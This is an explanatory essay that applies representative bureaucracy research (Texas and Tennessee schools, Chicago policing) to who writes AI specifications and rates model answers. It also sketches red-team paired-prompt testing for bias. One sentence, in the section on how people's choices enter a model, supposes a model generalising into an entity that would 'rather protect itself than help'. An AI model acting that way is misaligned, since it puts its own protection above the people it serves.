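# Does who writes an AI system's specification change how it treats people?

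## Representation in bureaucracies and the people behind an AI model

Representative bureaucracy is a theory in public administration about the link between who works in a government body and whom it serves well. It began as a worry about class, that senior officials from wealthy families might unintentionally run a country in the interest of wealthy families. Researchers have since applied the idea to race, sex, military service and past addiction, and have studied teachers, police officers, doctors and the staff of farm-loan offices.

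At companies that build AI models, a fairly small number of people write down how a model should behave, others judge its answers, and others try to provoke it into harmful ones. The finished model then answers people who had no part in this work. As with bureaucracies, the question is whether it would treat them differently if the company had hired a different team. There is little direct evidence on this, but research on bureaucracies goes back decades, so its vocabulary is a sensible place to start.

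### Passive, active and symbolic representation

Donald Kingsley coined the term "representative bureaucracy" in a 1944 book on the British civil service. According to *Theorizing Status Distance* (Groeneveld and Meier, 2022), the worry behind it was that Britain's first Labour government had to work through civil servants who did not share the working-class background of Labour's members of parliament. Kingsley cared about whether officials resembled the elected government and, only through it, the voters. David Bazelon, reviewing the book for Partisan Review (1945), took its main thesis to be that a country's administration always reflects its social structure, so a bureaucracy represents the ruling class whether or not anyone designs it to. As one example, Kingsley traced the Foreign Office's mistakes in the 1930s to the class and conservatism of its staff.

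American scholars turned this into a question about the public at large. Norton Long argued in 1952 that elected institutions were too small to represent all the interests of American society, and that the civil service, being larger and more varied, could represent some of those they missed. Frederick Mosher's *Democracy and the Public Service* (1968) then drew the distinction that the field still uses.

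Passive representation, in Mosher's sense, is the degree to which officials, taken together, "mirror the total society" in traits such as home region, family income, class, race and religion. Active representation occurs when an official presses for the interests of the people they supposedly represent. A police force can closely resemble the population it serves without its officers pressing for any group's interests. Mosher did not assume that passive representation led to active representation, and thought that scholars knew too little about how a person's background affected behaviour in office. The political scientist Kenneth Meier (2023) points out in *Representative Bureaucracy and Social Equity* that Mosher did not object to active representation as such, since the US Department of Agriculture and the Department of Labor exist to look after particular groups. Mosher feared active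 representation "run rampant", because many special interests combined do not amount to the general interest.

Symbolic representation, which requires no action from officials, came later as a separate idea, although Mosher had already noted the symbolic value of an open civil service. When members of the public see staff who resemble them, they trust the organisation more and cooperate more, and Van Ryzin and Riccucci (2017) argue in *Representative Bureaucracy* that this alone can improve results. But Headley, Wright and Meier (2021) argue in *Bureaucracy, Democracy, and Race* that the benefit depends on officials treating people at least tolerably well.

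### From origins to outcomes

Most of the theory of representative bureaucracy assumes that officials' origins shape their experience, which in turn shapes their values. Those values influence their decisions wherever the rules leave a choice, and the decisions change what happens to the people they deal with.

An official's background may fail to affect outcomes for several reasons. A benefits officer from a poor family may have no particular sympathy for claimants, or she may have sympathy but work under rules that fix every payment. She may interpret a rule generously for a claimant and have her supervisor reverse the decision, or get a payment approved for someone who never collects it. In the last two cases she has actively represented the claimant, but no statistic will show it. Early writers disagreed about how often officials' backgrounds lead to benefits for their group. In *Minority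 Groups in Public Bureaucracies*, Thompson (1976) contrasted Rosenbloom, who doubted that hiring more minority staff would have more than a marginal effect, with Kranz, who expected such staff to reflect their group's wishes "whether overtly or subconsciously". Thompson concluded that minority officials do act for their communities under certain circumstances, and that the task was to identify those circumstances.

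Most studies of representation in bureaucracies measure only who works there and what happens to the people they serve, which makes it hard to tell whether and how one affects the other. For example, a researcher may find that school districts with more Black teachers also have more Black pupils in classes for gifted children, but several different processes could produce that result.

The most obvious explanation is that officials decide differently for clients like themselves. A minority welfare officer might spend longer with a minority claimant and show that person how to fill in the form. The officer may be favouring the claimant or may understand the claimant better. Police forces pay extra for bilingual officers and clinics employ former addicts as drug counsellors because of what those people know. Meier argues that critics who see favouritism have never produced a case of it, and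 that majority clients usually lose nothing. Both points have some force, but data cannot rule out favouritism if they cannot distinguish it from skill.

An earlier essay, *Theoretical Frontiers in Representative Bureaucracy* (Meier, 2019), proposed a way to tell a wish for fairness from a wish to benefit one's own group. If African American children are 20 percent of a school's pupils but hold 10 percent of its gifted places, a teacher who wants fair treatment will push hard for more places at first and ease off as their share approaches 20 percent, while a teacher who wants more for the group will keep pushing. The two behave alike when the school is far from parity, so a researcher can't learn about motive from such schools. The test also fails if the teacher is trying to make up for unfairness outside the school, because that teacher would also keep pushing past 20 percent.

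Staff can also change the organisation's policy. Roch and colleagues, cited by Groeneveld and Meier, found that Georgia schools with more minority teachers relied more on in-school suspension and less on expulsion. Such a change affects every pupil, including those who never have a minority teacher.

Alternatively, clients may change their behavior. Women are more likely to report sexual assaults in cities with more women in the police, and this could happen even if every officer handled every report in the same way. Such a change in clients' behavior is called symbolic representation, and it looks the same as active representation in outcome data.

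Representation can also work through contagion, in which staff from one group change their behaviour because they work beside colleagues from another. They may pick up knowledge or become more careful about what they say and do. Danyao Li found less racial profiling of Latino drivers among white highway patrol officers who worked with Latino colleagues, but no such pattern among white officers who worked with Black colleagues. Meier and Xu (2022) note in *Critical thoughts about critical mass in representative bureaucracy* that if male officials start to serve women better because of their female colleagues, the gap between male and female officials narrows, so a study that compares the two will understate the effect of hiring women.

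Finally, a third factor may explain both who is hired and how clients are treated. *Is Active Representation an Organizational-Level Process?* reports that minority clients did better in organisations with more minority staff in parts that those clients never dealt with. Minority staff may have improved the whole organisation from below. Or the managers who recruit minority staff may also adopt policies that suit minority clients, in which case the hiring might have had no effect by itself. Bradbury and Kellough (2011), in *Representative Bureaucracy*, argue more generally that a correlation across organisations cannot show what any individual official did, and that inferring it is an ecological fallacy. They wanted studies of single decisions by individual officials, in which the client did not influence the result.

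### Conditions on the link

Four conditions come up again and again in attempts to explain why the link appears in some places and not in others.

Discretion is the room a decision-maker has to choose between permitted actions. An official with none cannot represent anybody, whatever his or her values.

Salience is how closely a decision relates to the trait that the official and the client share. For example, having an official of the same sex may matter when a woman reports a rape, but hardly at all when she renews a parking permit.

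Socialisation is the training and workplace pressure that make staff from different backgrounds act alike. Organisations reward people who serve the official mission, and Meier treats socialisation as the main barrier to representation once staff have discretion and the issue is salient.

Critical mass is the share of an organisation's members that a group must exceed before researchers expect it to affect decisions. The idea goes back to Rosabeth Moss Kanter's work on "token" women in companies. People often quote a threshold of 15 percent, though later estimates range from no threshold to 40 percent. Meier and Xu suggest that the estimates vary because only some decisions require allies. For example, a police officer can decide alone to let a driver off for a missed turn signal but needs allies to change the department's policy.

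Meier writes the role of such conditions as an equation. In slightly simplified notation,

B = b₁P + b₂C + b₃(P × C) + e

where B is the benefit to the represented group, P is passive representation, C is a condition such as discretion, and e is everything else. The effect on B of adding one unit of P is then b₁ + b₃C. If b₁ is near zero and b₃ is positive, more representation does nothing in jobs without discretion and a good deal in jobs with plenty of it. A study that lumps the two kinds of job together may report a small average effect that is true of neither.

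### How people's choices enter an AI model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant with fairly settled habits, and developers make most of the deliberate choices about how it treats people at this stage.

Some of those choices are made in the specification, a written document that describes how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open internal process: any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the result. Anthropic's document has a primary author who wrote most of it, with help from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith address *Claude's Constitution*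 chiefly to the model, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for human readers. They prefer to cultivate judgement where they can, and keep strict rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences. OpenAI combines a small set of rules that nobody can override with a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change.

The invented example below follows one request through the process. A man writes that a police officer stopped him, searched his car without asking and kept him in handcuffs for twenty minutes, and he wants to know what to do.

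The drafting team probably never wrote a line about complaints against the police. Its members wrote general instructions to assume that users mean well, be objective and not preach. They may have added worked examples. One of OpenAI's is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company, where the right answer provides the plan and the wrong one demands an ethical justification first. A team member who had been through a few roadside searches might have suggested the police complaint as an example, while one who had worked in a police department might have suggested a false complaint. Either example would influence how people and models apply the general instructions.

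The model then writes two answers to the man's message, and a rater picks the better one. One answer tells him to write down the officer's badge number, ask for any camera footage, check the deadline for a complaint and speak to a lawyer. The other first reminds him that officers have a difficult job, suggests he consider how things looked to them, and then mentions a lawyer. Some raters will find the second answer balanced and others will find it insulting. If the company instead gives another AI model the specification and asks it which answer fits the text better, the raters' opinions count for less and the drafters' wording counts for more.

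Preference training adjusts the model so that it gives answers like the ones that scored higher. In a common version, a separate program learns to give each answer a score s, such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean an even split, and a one-point lead for A means about 73 percent of raters prefer it. The scores therefore depend on who is in the rater pool. Suppose four fifths of the pool always prefer the answer that defends the officer and one fifth always prefer the practical one. The program settles on a lead of about 1.4 points for the first answer. It has no record that the minority all came from one part of town, or that they were the people most likely to send such a message. Training then pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer, often until it gives the minority's answer much less than one time in five.

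The effect could extend beyond the police. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, and might generalise to being the kind of entity that would rather protect itself than help. Similarly, a model that learns to defend police officers might start defending landlords and employers.

A red team then probes the model for harmful behaviour, before or after release. One tester resends the man's message under different names, or in a different dialect, and finds that some versions get the complaint procedure while others get advice to calm down. The tester reports this, and the company adds training examples, rewrites a passage of the specification or puts a filter on the product. If nobody on the team thinks to vary the name, the fault remains until a user notices it.

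None of these stages transmits people's choices perfectly. OpenAI says its models depart from the Model Spec because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, cannot cover every situation, and can generalise in ways nobody intended. Two drafting teams could therefore write noticeably different documents and still end up with models that behave much the same.

### What counts as treating people differently

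An AI model can treat people differently in two ways that matter here. Its answers may vary with who is asking, which the model might infer from a name, a dialect or a remark about going to the mosque. They may also vary with who is being discussed. For example, a shopkeeper who asks whether to call the police about some teenagers outside might get different advice depending on whether the message describes them as Somali or Norwegian. Researchers usually check for this with paired-prompt tests, in which they send requests that are identical except for the sign of identity and compare the answers.

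Some differences in how a model answers people are proper. If the man in handcuffs mentions that he isn't a citizen, a good answer will address his immigration status. A tester therefore has to vary only the personal details that should make no difference. Choosing those details requires judgement, and people from different backgrounds may disagree about which ones they are.

### Single cases and general policies

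Officials such as police officers and teachers decide individual cases, so researchers can compare what happens when an official shares a trait with the driver or child in front of them and when they don't. The people who draft an AI specification never meet the user, and a sentence they write about assuming good intentions applies to a man who has been arrested, an officer asking about a difficult driver, and everyone else who uses the model.

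A specification is closer to a statute in that respect. Meier describes how officials on the retirement side of US Social Security had very little discretion, so their own prejudices had little effect on their decisions. The law itself was biased because it excluded farm workers and domestic servants, who were more likely to be African American, and tied pensions partly to past earnings. If there had been more Black officials, they would have had to apply the same exclusions. A version of the paired-prompt test would also have missed the bias, since officials would have turned down both a Black farm worker and a white one.

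The comparison with a statute isn't exact, because a specification that relies on judgement leaves the model a good deal of discretion. But police officers differ in their inclinations, so a driver who meets a harsh one today may meet a lenient one next month. Every copy of a model has had the same training, so if it tends to favour the officer's side of the story, it does so for everyone who writes in about a police search.

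## Teachers and pupils of the same race or sex

A teacher's background should be more likely than other officials' to affect individual decisions, because teachers spend a year with the same children and decide mostly alone whom to encourage. Standardised tests also give researchers a common measure of how the children did. Partly for these reasons, researchers have studied representation in schools more than in any other public service.

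### Women mathematics teachers in Texas

In the 1990s researchers regularly found that minority staff helped minority clients, but they couldn't find the same link for women. John Hindera found none at the federal agency that handles complaints of job discrimination, and Sally Selden found none in government housing aid for farmers. In *Lipstick and Logarithms*, Keiser, Wilkins and colleagues (2002) argued that these were the wrong places to look, because an official's sex matters only if the official has discretion and the issue is salient for women. An issue can be salient because a policy benefits women as a group, because the official's sex changes how the client and the official deal with each other, or because political campaigns have made it a women's issue. Housing for farmers met none of these conditions. Girls' mathematics seemed much more promising, since American girls scored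 below boys on mathematics tests and teachers have discretion because head teachers rarely visit lessons.

Keiser and colleagues compared the share of women among mathematics teachers at 607 Texas high schools with the share of girls who passed the state's tests from 1995 to 1998. They controlled for poverty, race, teachers' pay and class size. Each additional percentage point of women among the mathematics teachers was associated with a pass rate for girls 0.055 points higher on the exit exam. At that rate, a school where women taught all the mathematics would have a pass rate for girls about 5.5 points higher than a school where men did, which is more than boys' 4.1-point lead over girls in Texas. Actual schools differ less than that, and a difference of one standard deviation in the share of women corresponded to about a quarter of the boys' lead.

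Boys also did better in schools with more women teaching mathematics, which suggests that some of the effect had nothing to do with representation. Girls gained more, but because boys gained too, the gap would close by less than a quarter. Women with a talent for mathematics may have had fewer other careers open to them, in which case the women who taught it would have been better teachers than the men. According to Meier, studies of schools consistently find that women teach better than men, but usually report it in a footnote.

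The researchers found no link in grades 3, 5 and 6, where girls and boys scored about the same. That result is useful as a check on the method, because if well-run districts happened to employ more women to teach mathematics, the younger children in those districts should have scored higher too. The researchers also took the result as a sign that a teacher's sex is irrelevant where there is no gap to close. It is less useful for that, because Texas does not certify specialist mathematics teachers for primary schools, so the women in question weren't teaching the younger children.

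Teachers' discretion appeared to matter a good deal. In this part of the analysis, Keiser and colleagues compared the share of women among all teachers with girls' average scores on the SAT, a university admissions test. In schools with more than 14 teachers per administrator, each additional percentage point of women teachers was associated with a 3.4-point higher average score for girls, compared with 0.85 points in schools with closer supervision. For passes in advanced courses that earn college credit, the link was strong in the less closely supervised schools and almost zero in the others. However, the number of teachers per administrator is a crude measure of discretion because it also depends on a district's size and budget.

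### Random assignment in Tennessee

The Texas schools chose their teachers, and families partly chose their schools, so controls can remove only part of the resulting bias. A Tennessee experiment in the late 1980s avoided much of this problem, although it was designed to study class size. It randomly assigned pupils and teachers to classes within each participating school. As a result, some Black children in the early grades had a Black teacher while others in the same school had a white one, for reasons unrelated to the children.

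*Teachers, Race, and Student Achievement in a Randomized Experiment* (Thomas Dee, 2004) estimated from those classes that a year with a teacher of the same race raised mathematics and reading scores by roughly three to four percentile points for both Black and white pupils. *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers* (Gershenson, Hart and colleagues, 2022) followed the children into adulthood. Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher between kindergarten and third grade were 9 percentage points more likely to finish high school than Black schoolmates who had none, and 6 points more likely to enrol in college. Black teachers had no significant long-run effect on white pupils.

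These are large effects for something that happened before the age of ten, and the design is much stronger than a comparison between schools. Teachers' race wasn't randomized, so Black and white teachers may have differed in training or experience. But a teacher who was better in general would have raised everybody's scores, whereas Dee found that Black and white pupils each did better with teachers of their own race. General teaching skill is therefore a less convincing explanation in Tennessee than in Texas. The finding also means that replacing a white teacher with a Black one in a mixed class would have raised Black pupils' test scores and lowered white pupils' scores, at least for that year.

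A test score depends on the pupil's effort as well as the teacher's, so it cannot separate active from symbolic representation. Entry to a gifted programme usually depends more directly on the teacher, who has to notice and recommend the child. *Disentangling the Causal Mechanisms of Representative Bureaucracy* (Nicholson-Crotty, Grissom and colleagues, 2016) used national data on individual pupils and found that Black children were more likely to enter such programmes when their classroom teacher was Black. Because the data matched each child to a teacher, this finding is harder to explain by general differences between districts. However, a child might also earn a place by working harder for a Black teacher.

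### The same test in forty-four countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American. In *Representative Bureaucracy and the Policy Environment*, An, Song and Meier (2022) considered girls' mathematics a good case to study in other countries because every country has girls and boys and most have mathematics teachers of both sexes. They used a 2011 international test of eighth-grade pupils that sampled about 4,000 in each country and linked each pupil to a particular teacher. They ran the same regression separately for forty-four countries.

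Having a woman teacher was linked to better results for girls in only five places: Taiwan, Slovenia, Chile, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. In six others (Bahrain, Jordan, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), the link was strongly negative. The remaining thirty-three, including the United States, showed no significant link. With forty-four tests at the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in each direction, so the effect is probably real in some countries, though it is clearly not a general rule.

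The result does not contradict the Texas one as directly as it might seem to, because the two studies measure different things. Keiser and colleagues mainly asked whether girls did better in schools with more women teaching mathematics. An and colleagues asked whether girls gained more than boys from having a woman. Their key number is

(girls with a woman − girls with a man) − (boys with a woman − boys with a man)

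where each term is an average score after controls. If women are better teachers and raise everyone's score by ten points, this comes to zero. In fact pupils of both sexes did somewhat better with women across the whole sample. The test also leaves out anything that women teachers do for girls outside their own classes, such as getting a school to change its rules or serving as an example to girls whom they don't teach.

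The samples also include few teachers. Four thousand pupils in classes of twenty-five have only 160 teachers, and a study that small could easily miss an effect as modest as Dee's. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the average across all forty-four countries was negative.

An and colleagues explain the variation by political conditions. They scored each country from 0 to 9 on women's political, economic and social rights and estimated the extra benefit to girls, in test points, as

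−70.7 + 11.0 × (equality score)

which turns positive at a score of about 6.4. The equation has the same form as Meier's, with gender equality as the condition. Their reasoning is that a teacher takes a risk by acting on behalf of girls, and that laws in favour of women tell her that others will accept it. A similar equation for the share of women in the national legislature turns positive at about 27 percent. When they put both measures into one model, only the equality score remained significant.

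The pattern looks weaker country by country. Nine countries in the sample scored 7 or more for equality, but only two of them, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, had a significant positive link. Chile, Slovenia and Taiwan also had one, despite lower scores. The slope may depend heavily on the six countries with negative links at the low end of the equality scale, although it survived when the researchers dropped countries one at a time and when they controlled for region. Those six are also unusual cases. Meier suggests that a country which discriminates against women may give girls women teachers as a form of segregation. If very few girls there are taught mathematics by a man, those who are probably attend unusual schools, and comparing them with other girls may measure differences between schools more than the effect of the teachers.

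### Publication bias and favourable settings

Meier, who co-wrote both the Texas study and the forty-four-country study, takes the latter as indirect evidence that the literature overstates the effect. If forty-four researchers had each studied one country, and those who found no clear link had not published, readers would have seen five papers supporting the theory and six against it, without knowing that three quarters of the countries showed no clear link. If journals or authors had also distrusted results that contradicted the theory, only the five supporting papers would have been published.

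The choice of setting has a similar effect even if researchers publish everything. Since 2002 the theory has predicted effects where officials have discretion and the shared trait is salient, so most researchers have sensibly looked there. Their findings may all be correct for the places they studied, but the average of those findings does not estimate what would happen in a typical government office. Girls' mathematics was supposed to be a favourable case, yet thirty-three countries showed no link. A defender of the theory can reply that sex was not salient in those countries, but then it is hard to distinguish a salient trait from one that happened to show a link. The theory is testable only if somebody decides which cases are salient before seeing the results.

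### Pooled results

The meta-analysis *How Bureaucratic Representation Affects Public Organizational Performance* (Ding, Lu and Riccucci, 2021) combined 648 effect sizes from 80 studies and found that representation had a positive effect on performance overall. The strength of the effect varied with the trait that officials and clients shared, the type of representation, the level of the hierarchy, and how researchers measured performance. Active and symbolic representation had about equal effects, and representation among front-line staff improved performance more than representation among managers.

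Wang (2024), in *Does symbolic representation matter?*, covered only symbolic representation and collected 286 effect sizes from 28 studies. To put them on one scale, Wang turned most of them into correlations using

r = √(t² / (t² + df))

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations. The pooled result was 0.062, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.093.

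If half the public deals with an official of its own group, and half the public is satisfied, a correlation of 0.062 would mean that about 53 percent of matched people are satisfied, compared with 47 percent of unmatched people. Small correlations can still matter. By the same formula, the Texas result for the mathematics exit exam is a correlation of about 0.08, and that effect was as much as a quarter of the gap between boys and girls.

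The results also vary widely around the average. Of the 286 effects, 172 were positive, 98 were negative and 16 were zero. Wang's estimates imply that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is larger than the average. If they follow a bell curve, the effect would be negative in about a quarter of settings. Similar experiments can also give different results. In one by Norma Riccucci and colleagues, women said they were more willing to recycle when more of the officials in charge were women, while men became less willing. Some of the same researchers found no such effect in a similar experiment on emergency preparedness, and neither did another researcher in one on criminal justice.

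Wang then tested which features of a study went with stronger effects:

| Comparison | Difference in effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Managers rather than front-line staff | −0.131 | 0.049 |
| Observational data rather than an experiment | −0.088 | 0.049 |
| Less salient rather than highly salient policy area | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| Data from outside the United States | 0.021 | 0.049 |

The clearest difference is that the effect is larger for front-line staff than for managers, by about twice the size of the pooled effect. A woman at the head of an agency is a more prominent symbol than a woman at the counter, but most people never meet the head of an agency, just as most users never meet the people who draft an AI specification. Managers may instead influence how their staff behave, which studies of the public's reactions rarely capture. In Texas, the link between women teachers and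 girls' success in advanced courses was several times stronger in schools with more women managers. On the mathematics exit exam, the link was weaker in such schools, and Keiser and colleagues suggest that managers have little influence over how anyone teaches mathematics.

Salience made almost no difference in Wang's results. People responded about as much to officials like themselves in areas such as environmental protection as in policing or education. This doesn't refute the argument about girls' mathematics, which was mainly about what officials do. But there is less direct evidence that salience matters than its role in the theory would suggest, and much of it comes from comparing studies that found an effect with studies that didn't.

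The larger effects in experiments may be partly artificial. Most of the experiments were surveys about imaginary agencies, and Meier points out that researchers sometimes gave those agencies far more women or minority staff than any real agency has, so that respondents would notice.

Wang also looked for publication bias and found no significant sign of it, but the tests were not very powerful. Only three of the 28 studies were unpublished, and the published ones had effects larger by 0.081 (standard error 0.093). The tests could have missed a bias as large as the whole pooled effect. They also cannot detect whether researchers chose favourable places to study.

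### The charge of partiality

If a Black teacher does get more Black children into the gifted class, some people would call that unfair. Hong-Hai Lim made the fullest case for this view in a 2006 article in Public Administration Review. Lim argued that an official who gives a client of the same group something they wouldn't otherwise qualify for is being partial, and public officials are supposed to be impartial. Lim accepted that partiality was only one possible explanation for the link between who works in an organisation and who benefits. Agyapong notes in *A Critical Assessment of Representative Bureaucracy* (2018) that Lim also described how minority clients could benefit without favours, when minority officials restrain their colleagues and gradually make them more sympathetic to those clients.

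Meier replies that Lim never showed that partiality occurred, and that a teacher who understands a pupil better and teaches her more is only doing the job. Meier also cites studies of schools, fire services, child support and job centres to show that other groups rarely lose. In these studies, minority clients or women gained, and others lost nothing or also gained. In several studies, the link also weakened as the disadvantaged group approached parity, which under Meier's test suggests a wish for fairness.

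Meier also cites interviews. In China, Xu and Meier found that girls did better in mathematics with women teachers, but the teachers and administrators they interviewed, women and men alike, all said they treated pupils the same regardless of sex. Further analysis suggested that girls responded more than boys to equal treatment, possibly because they got less of it elsewhere. Women mathematics teachers in India, the United States and the Netherlands gave similar answers. In a rural school in the American South with many immigrant children, a few teachers saw themselves as representing those children, but most of the teachers who supported the children spoke instead of a professional duty to help every child.

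The interviews are weak evidence about favouritism, because few teachers would admit to it and some may not notice they are doing it. They are better evidence about what teachers think their job is. Still, they make deliberate favouritism look less common than the term "active representation" implies.

The argument that nobody loses is stronger, but it depends on what is being handed out. One girl passing mathematics doesn't stop anyone else from passing, but when a gifted class has only twenty places, a child who gets in may keep another out. Meier says that the results bureaucracies seek don't come in a fixed quantity, which is true of learning but less true of places. The Tennessee scores also pose a problem for this argument, because white children did better with white teachers. Even so, a loss to one group doesn't prove partiality. If white teachers had been overlooking able Black children,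 fairer decisions would have taken places from some white children who had them only because of the oversight.

Gregg Van Ryzin asked members of the public how fair it was for a teacher to give a struggling pupil extra help and a second try at an exam. Men thought it less fair when a woman did this for a girl, but had no such objection when a man did it for a boy. Meier attributes this to sexism. Meier also says that extra help is part of teaching, whereas a second try is fair only if everyone can have one.

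If the benefit comes from understanding or attitude, staff from other groups could learn to provide it. Agyapong argues that officials of any background can take on the role of looking after a disadvantaged group, and that training, as well as hiring, should aim at this. John Hindera and Cheryl Young found that in offices where minority staff were the largest group, white staff also tended to make decisions that benefited minority clients. Meier and Xu found a similar pattern in China, where girls taught mathematics by men got higher marks when more of the men's colleagues were women.

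## Police officers in Chicago and doctors in Florida

Comparing officials from different groups is fair only if they deal with similar people in similar conditions, and police officers and doctors often don't. Commanders send Black and white officers to different neighbourhoods at different hours, and some doctors see much sicker patients than others. Two of the best-known American findings on representation differ mainly in how well the researchers handled this problem. In Chicago, researchers compared officers who had the same patrol in the same month, and found that Black officers made far fewer stops and arrests than white officers. In Florida, another team adjusted for newborns' most common medical conditions and found that Black babies were more likely to survive with Black doctors. Most of the Florida effect disappeared when other researchers adjusted for one more condition.

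### The same patrol on different Tuesdays

Research on police diversity was inconclusive for a long time. The legal scholar David Sklansky reviewed it in 2005 and concluded that "we simply do not know" what difference diversity makes. One reason was that researchers could usually see how many stops or arrests officers had made in a large area, but not who had been on duty where, or how often officers had finished a shift without stopping anyone.

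*The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago* (Ba, Knox and colleagues, 2021) uses records obtained through three years of open-records requests and appeals. The records list each officer's race, sex and daily patrol assignment, along with stops, arrests and uses of force from 2012 to 2015. The researchers excluded senior ranks, double shifts and special duties such as protests, which left 2.9 million shifts by nearly 7,000 officers.

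Simple averages from these records would have been misleading because officers of different races worked in different places and at different hours. Black officers worked in districts with 47 percent more violent crime per person than other officers' districts. In Wentworth, a district on the South Side, white officers worked almost entirely between 4 p.m. and midnight, while Black officers were more likely to work in the middle of the day. An officer will probably make more arrests on an evening shift than at noon.

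The researchers therefore compared officers only if they had worked the same beat and shift, on the same day of the week, in the same month. A beat is a patrol task that usually covers less than a square mile. For example, they compared the officers who patrolled beat 251 on Tuesday evenings in January 2012.

The officers' schedules depended mostly on a calendar. They typically worked six days and then had two off. Because that eight-day cycle doesn't match the week, an officer who patrolled on the first Tuesday of January would usually be off on another Tuesday that month, and a colleague would take the beat. The department set the calendar late in the previous year, before anyone could know which Tuesday would be busy.

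The main calculation is a regression. In simplified notation,

Y = a + bR + e

where Y is the number of stops an officer makes in a shift, R is 1 for a Black officer and 0 for a white one, and e is everything else. The constant a takes a different value for each combination of month, weekday, shift and beat. Anything that those Tuesday evenings had in common, such as the usual level of crime, therefore drops out of the comparison, even if nobody measured it. The number b is the average difference between Black and white officers in the same conditions.

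A combination can contribute to b only if officers of both races worked it. Officers from more than one racial group worked 45 percent of the 653,087 combinations, and the others were mostly small patrol tasks. Nearly all officers worked at least one shift that allowed a comparison, so the results don't come from an unusual few. A commander could still have biased the comparison by, say, sending mostly white officers on the one Tuesday when a protest was due. Ba and colleagues think such assignments were extremely rare.

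After adjusting for when and where officers worked, Black officers made 15.16 fewer stops and 1.93 fewer arrests per 100 shifts than white officers, and used force 0.10 fewer times. These differences are 29, 21 and 32 percent of white officers' citywide averages. Without the adjustment, the gap in arrests would have been 3.65, so nearly half of that gap came from when and where officers worked.

Counting shifts in which an officer took no action also mattered. When the researchers left these shifts out, as many earlier studies had to, Black officers appeared to make slightly more arrests than white officers, although the difference was not significant. For example, suppose that over 100 shifts each, a white officer makes one arrest on each of ten shifts and a Black officer makes two on each of four. The Black officer has made fewer arrests, eight rather than ten. But if the data include only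 shifts with an arrest, the Black officer averages two arrests per shift and the white officer one.

### Where the difference was largest

| Activity | Black officers' difference from white officers, per 100 shifts | As a share of white officers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of Black civilians | −12.55 | 39% |
| Stops of white civilians | −1.31 | 17% |
| Stops of Hispanic civilians | −1.32 | 12% |
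| Stops for loitering | −0.34 | 48% |
| Stops for suspicious behaviour | −5.72 | 31% |
| Arrests for drug offences | −0.31 | 27% |
| Arrests for violent crime | −0.23 | 10% |
| Force against Black civilians | −0.08 | 38% |

Black civilians account for more than four fifths of the total gap in stops. This is partly because Chicago police stop Black people more often overall, but the proportional gap was also more than twice as large for Black civilians as for white ones. The gap was widest in majority-Black districts.

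These figures are also some of the better evidence that discretion matters. An officer has little choice about how to respond to an assault, but a lot of choice about whether to treat a man on a corner as suspicious. The gap was small for violent crime and much larger for loitering and drugs. In Texas, Keiser and colleagues had to compare schools with different numbers of administrators, which may differ in other ways too. Here the same officers were doing the same job, and only the kind of offence varied. The evidence is still imperfect, because arrests for drugs and for violent crime fell by about the same amount in absolute terms. The drop in drug arrests is larger as a percentage because white officers made only about half as many drug arrests as violent-crime arrests.

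Shared race can't explain all of the Chicago results. Hispanic officers made 6 percent fewer stops than white officers, mainly because they stopped fewer Black civilians. They stopped Hispanic civilians about as often as white officers did. Female officers used force 28 percent less than male officers, and four fifths of that difference was in force against Black civilians. "Active representation" describes both patterns poorly. They may have as much to do with how white officers and male officers treated Black people as with loyalty among Hispanic or female officers.

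Black officers might also help Black civilians without trying to. Dahan and Gilad, in *Representative Bureaucracy and Impartial Policing*, analysed more than two million vehicle stops by four police departments. Black officers did not favour Black drivers, but they used their discretion less than white officers did, which reduced racial disparities. If police direct most of their optional searches at Black drivers, an officer who searches fewer drivers of every race will mostly spare Black drivers. This general restraint probably explains part of the Chicago result, since Black officers there also stopped fewer white civilians. It doesn't easily explain why the proportional drop was so much larger for Black civilians.

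### What the Chicago numbers mean

Ba and colleagues could not see what civilians had done before an officer stopped them, so they could not tell whether white officers had harassed Black people who had done nothing wrong or Black officers had overlooked real offences. They point out, however, that the gap was mostly in minor offences, which suggests that residents gave up little safety.

The estimates also include more than the effect of race. A Black officer in Chicago may speak a different dialect from a white colleague, or have grown up in a different neighbourhood or had a different education, and any of these could affect how the officer works. The researchers deliberately left such differences in because they wanted to know what residents could expect if a commander sent a Black officer to a beat instead of a white one, and any such differences would come with the officer.

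The gap between Black and white officers isn't the same as the effect of hiring more Black officers. New recruits may differ from those who joined decades ago, and a department with more Black officers would assign its officers differently. If it moved the white officers who used the most force out of Black neighbourhoods, residents there would be better off, but a new study would find a smaller gap between Black and white officers.

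Studies in other cities have found similar differences. Hoekstra and Sloan (2020), in *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?*, analyzed more than two million emergency calls in two cities where dispatchers had no discretion over which officer to send. White officers used force 60 percent more often than Black officers. This means Black officers used it about 38 percent less often, close to the Chicago figure of 32 percent.

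*Political Diversity in U.S. Police Agencies* (2024), by a team that included the Chicago researchers, found that Black officers used force less in Houston as well. The team also matched police rosters to voter files and found few differences between Democratic and Republican officers working in the same conditions. In these two cities, race was a better guide than party to how an officer behaves on patrol, even though Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply about policing.

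### Socialisation and contagion in police forces

Vicky Wilkins and Brian Williams had reported nearly the opposite in a 2008 article, "Black or Blue". They compared police divisions in San Diego and found more racial profiling of drivers in divisions with more Black officers. They attributed this to socialisation, arguing that Black officers may feel a particular need to show colleagues that they are police officers first.

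Another possible explanation is that San Diego, like Chicago, sent its Black officers disproportionately to Black districts with a lot of crime. Its divisions with many Black officers could then have had more profiling even if those officers profiled less than their white colleagues. Wilkins and Williams compared whole divisions, so they could not rule this out. Police departments differ, though, so they may still have been right about San Diego.

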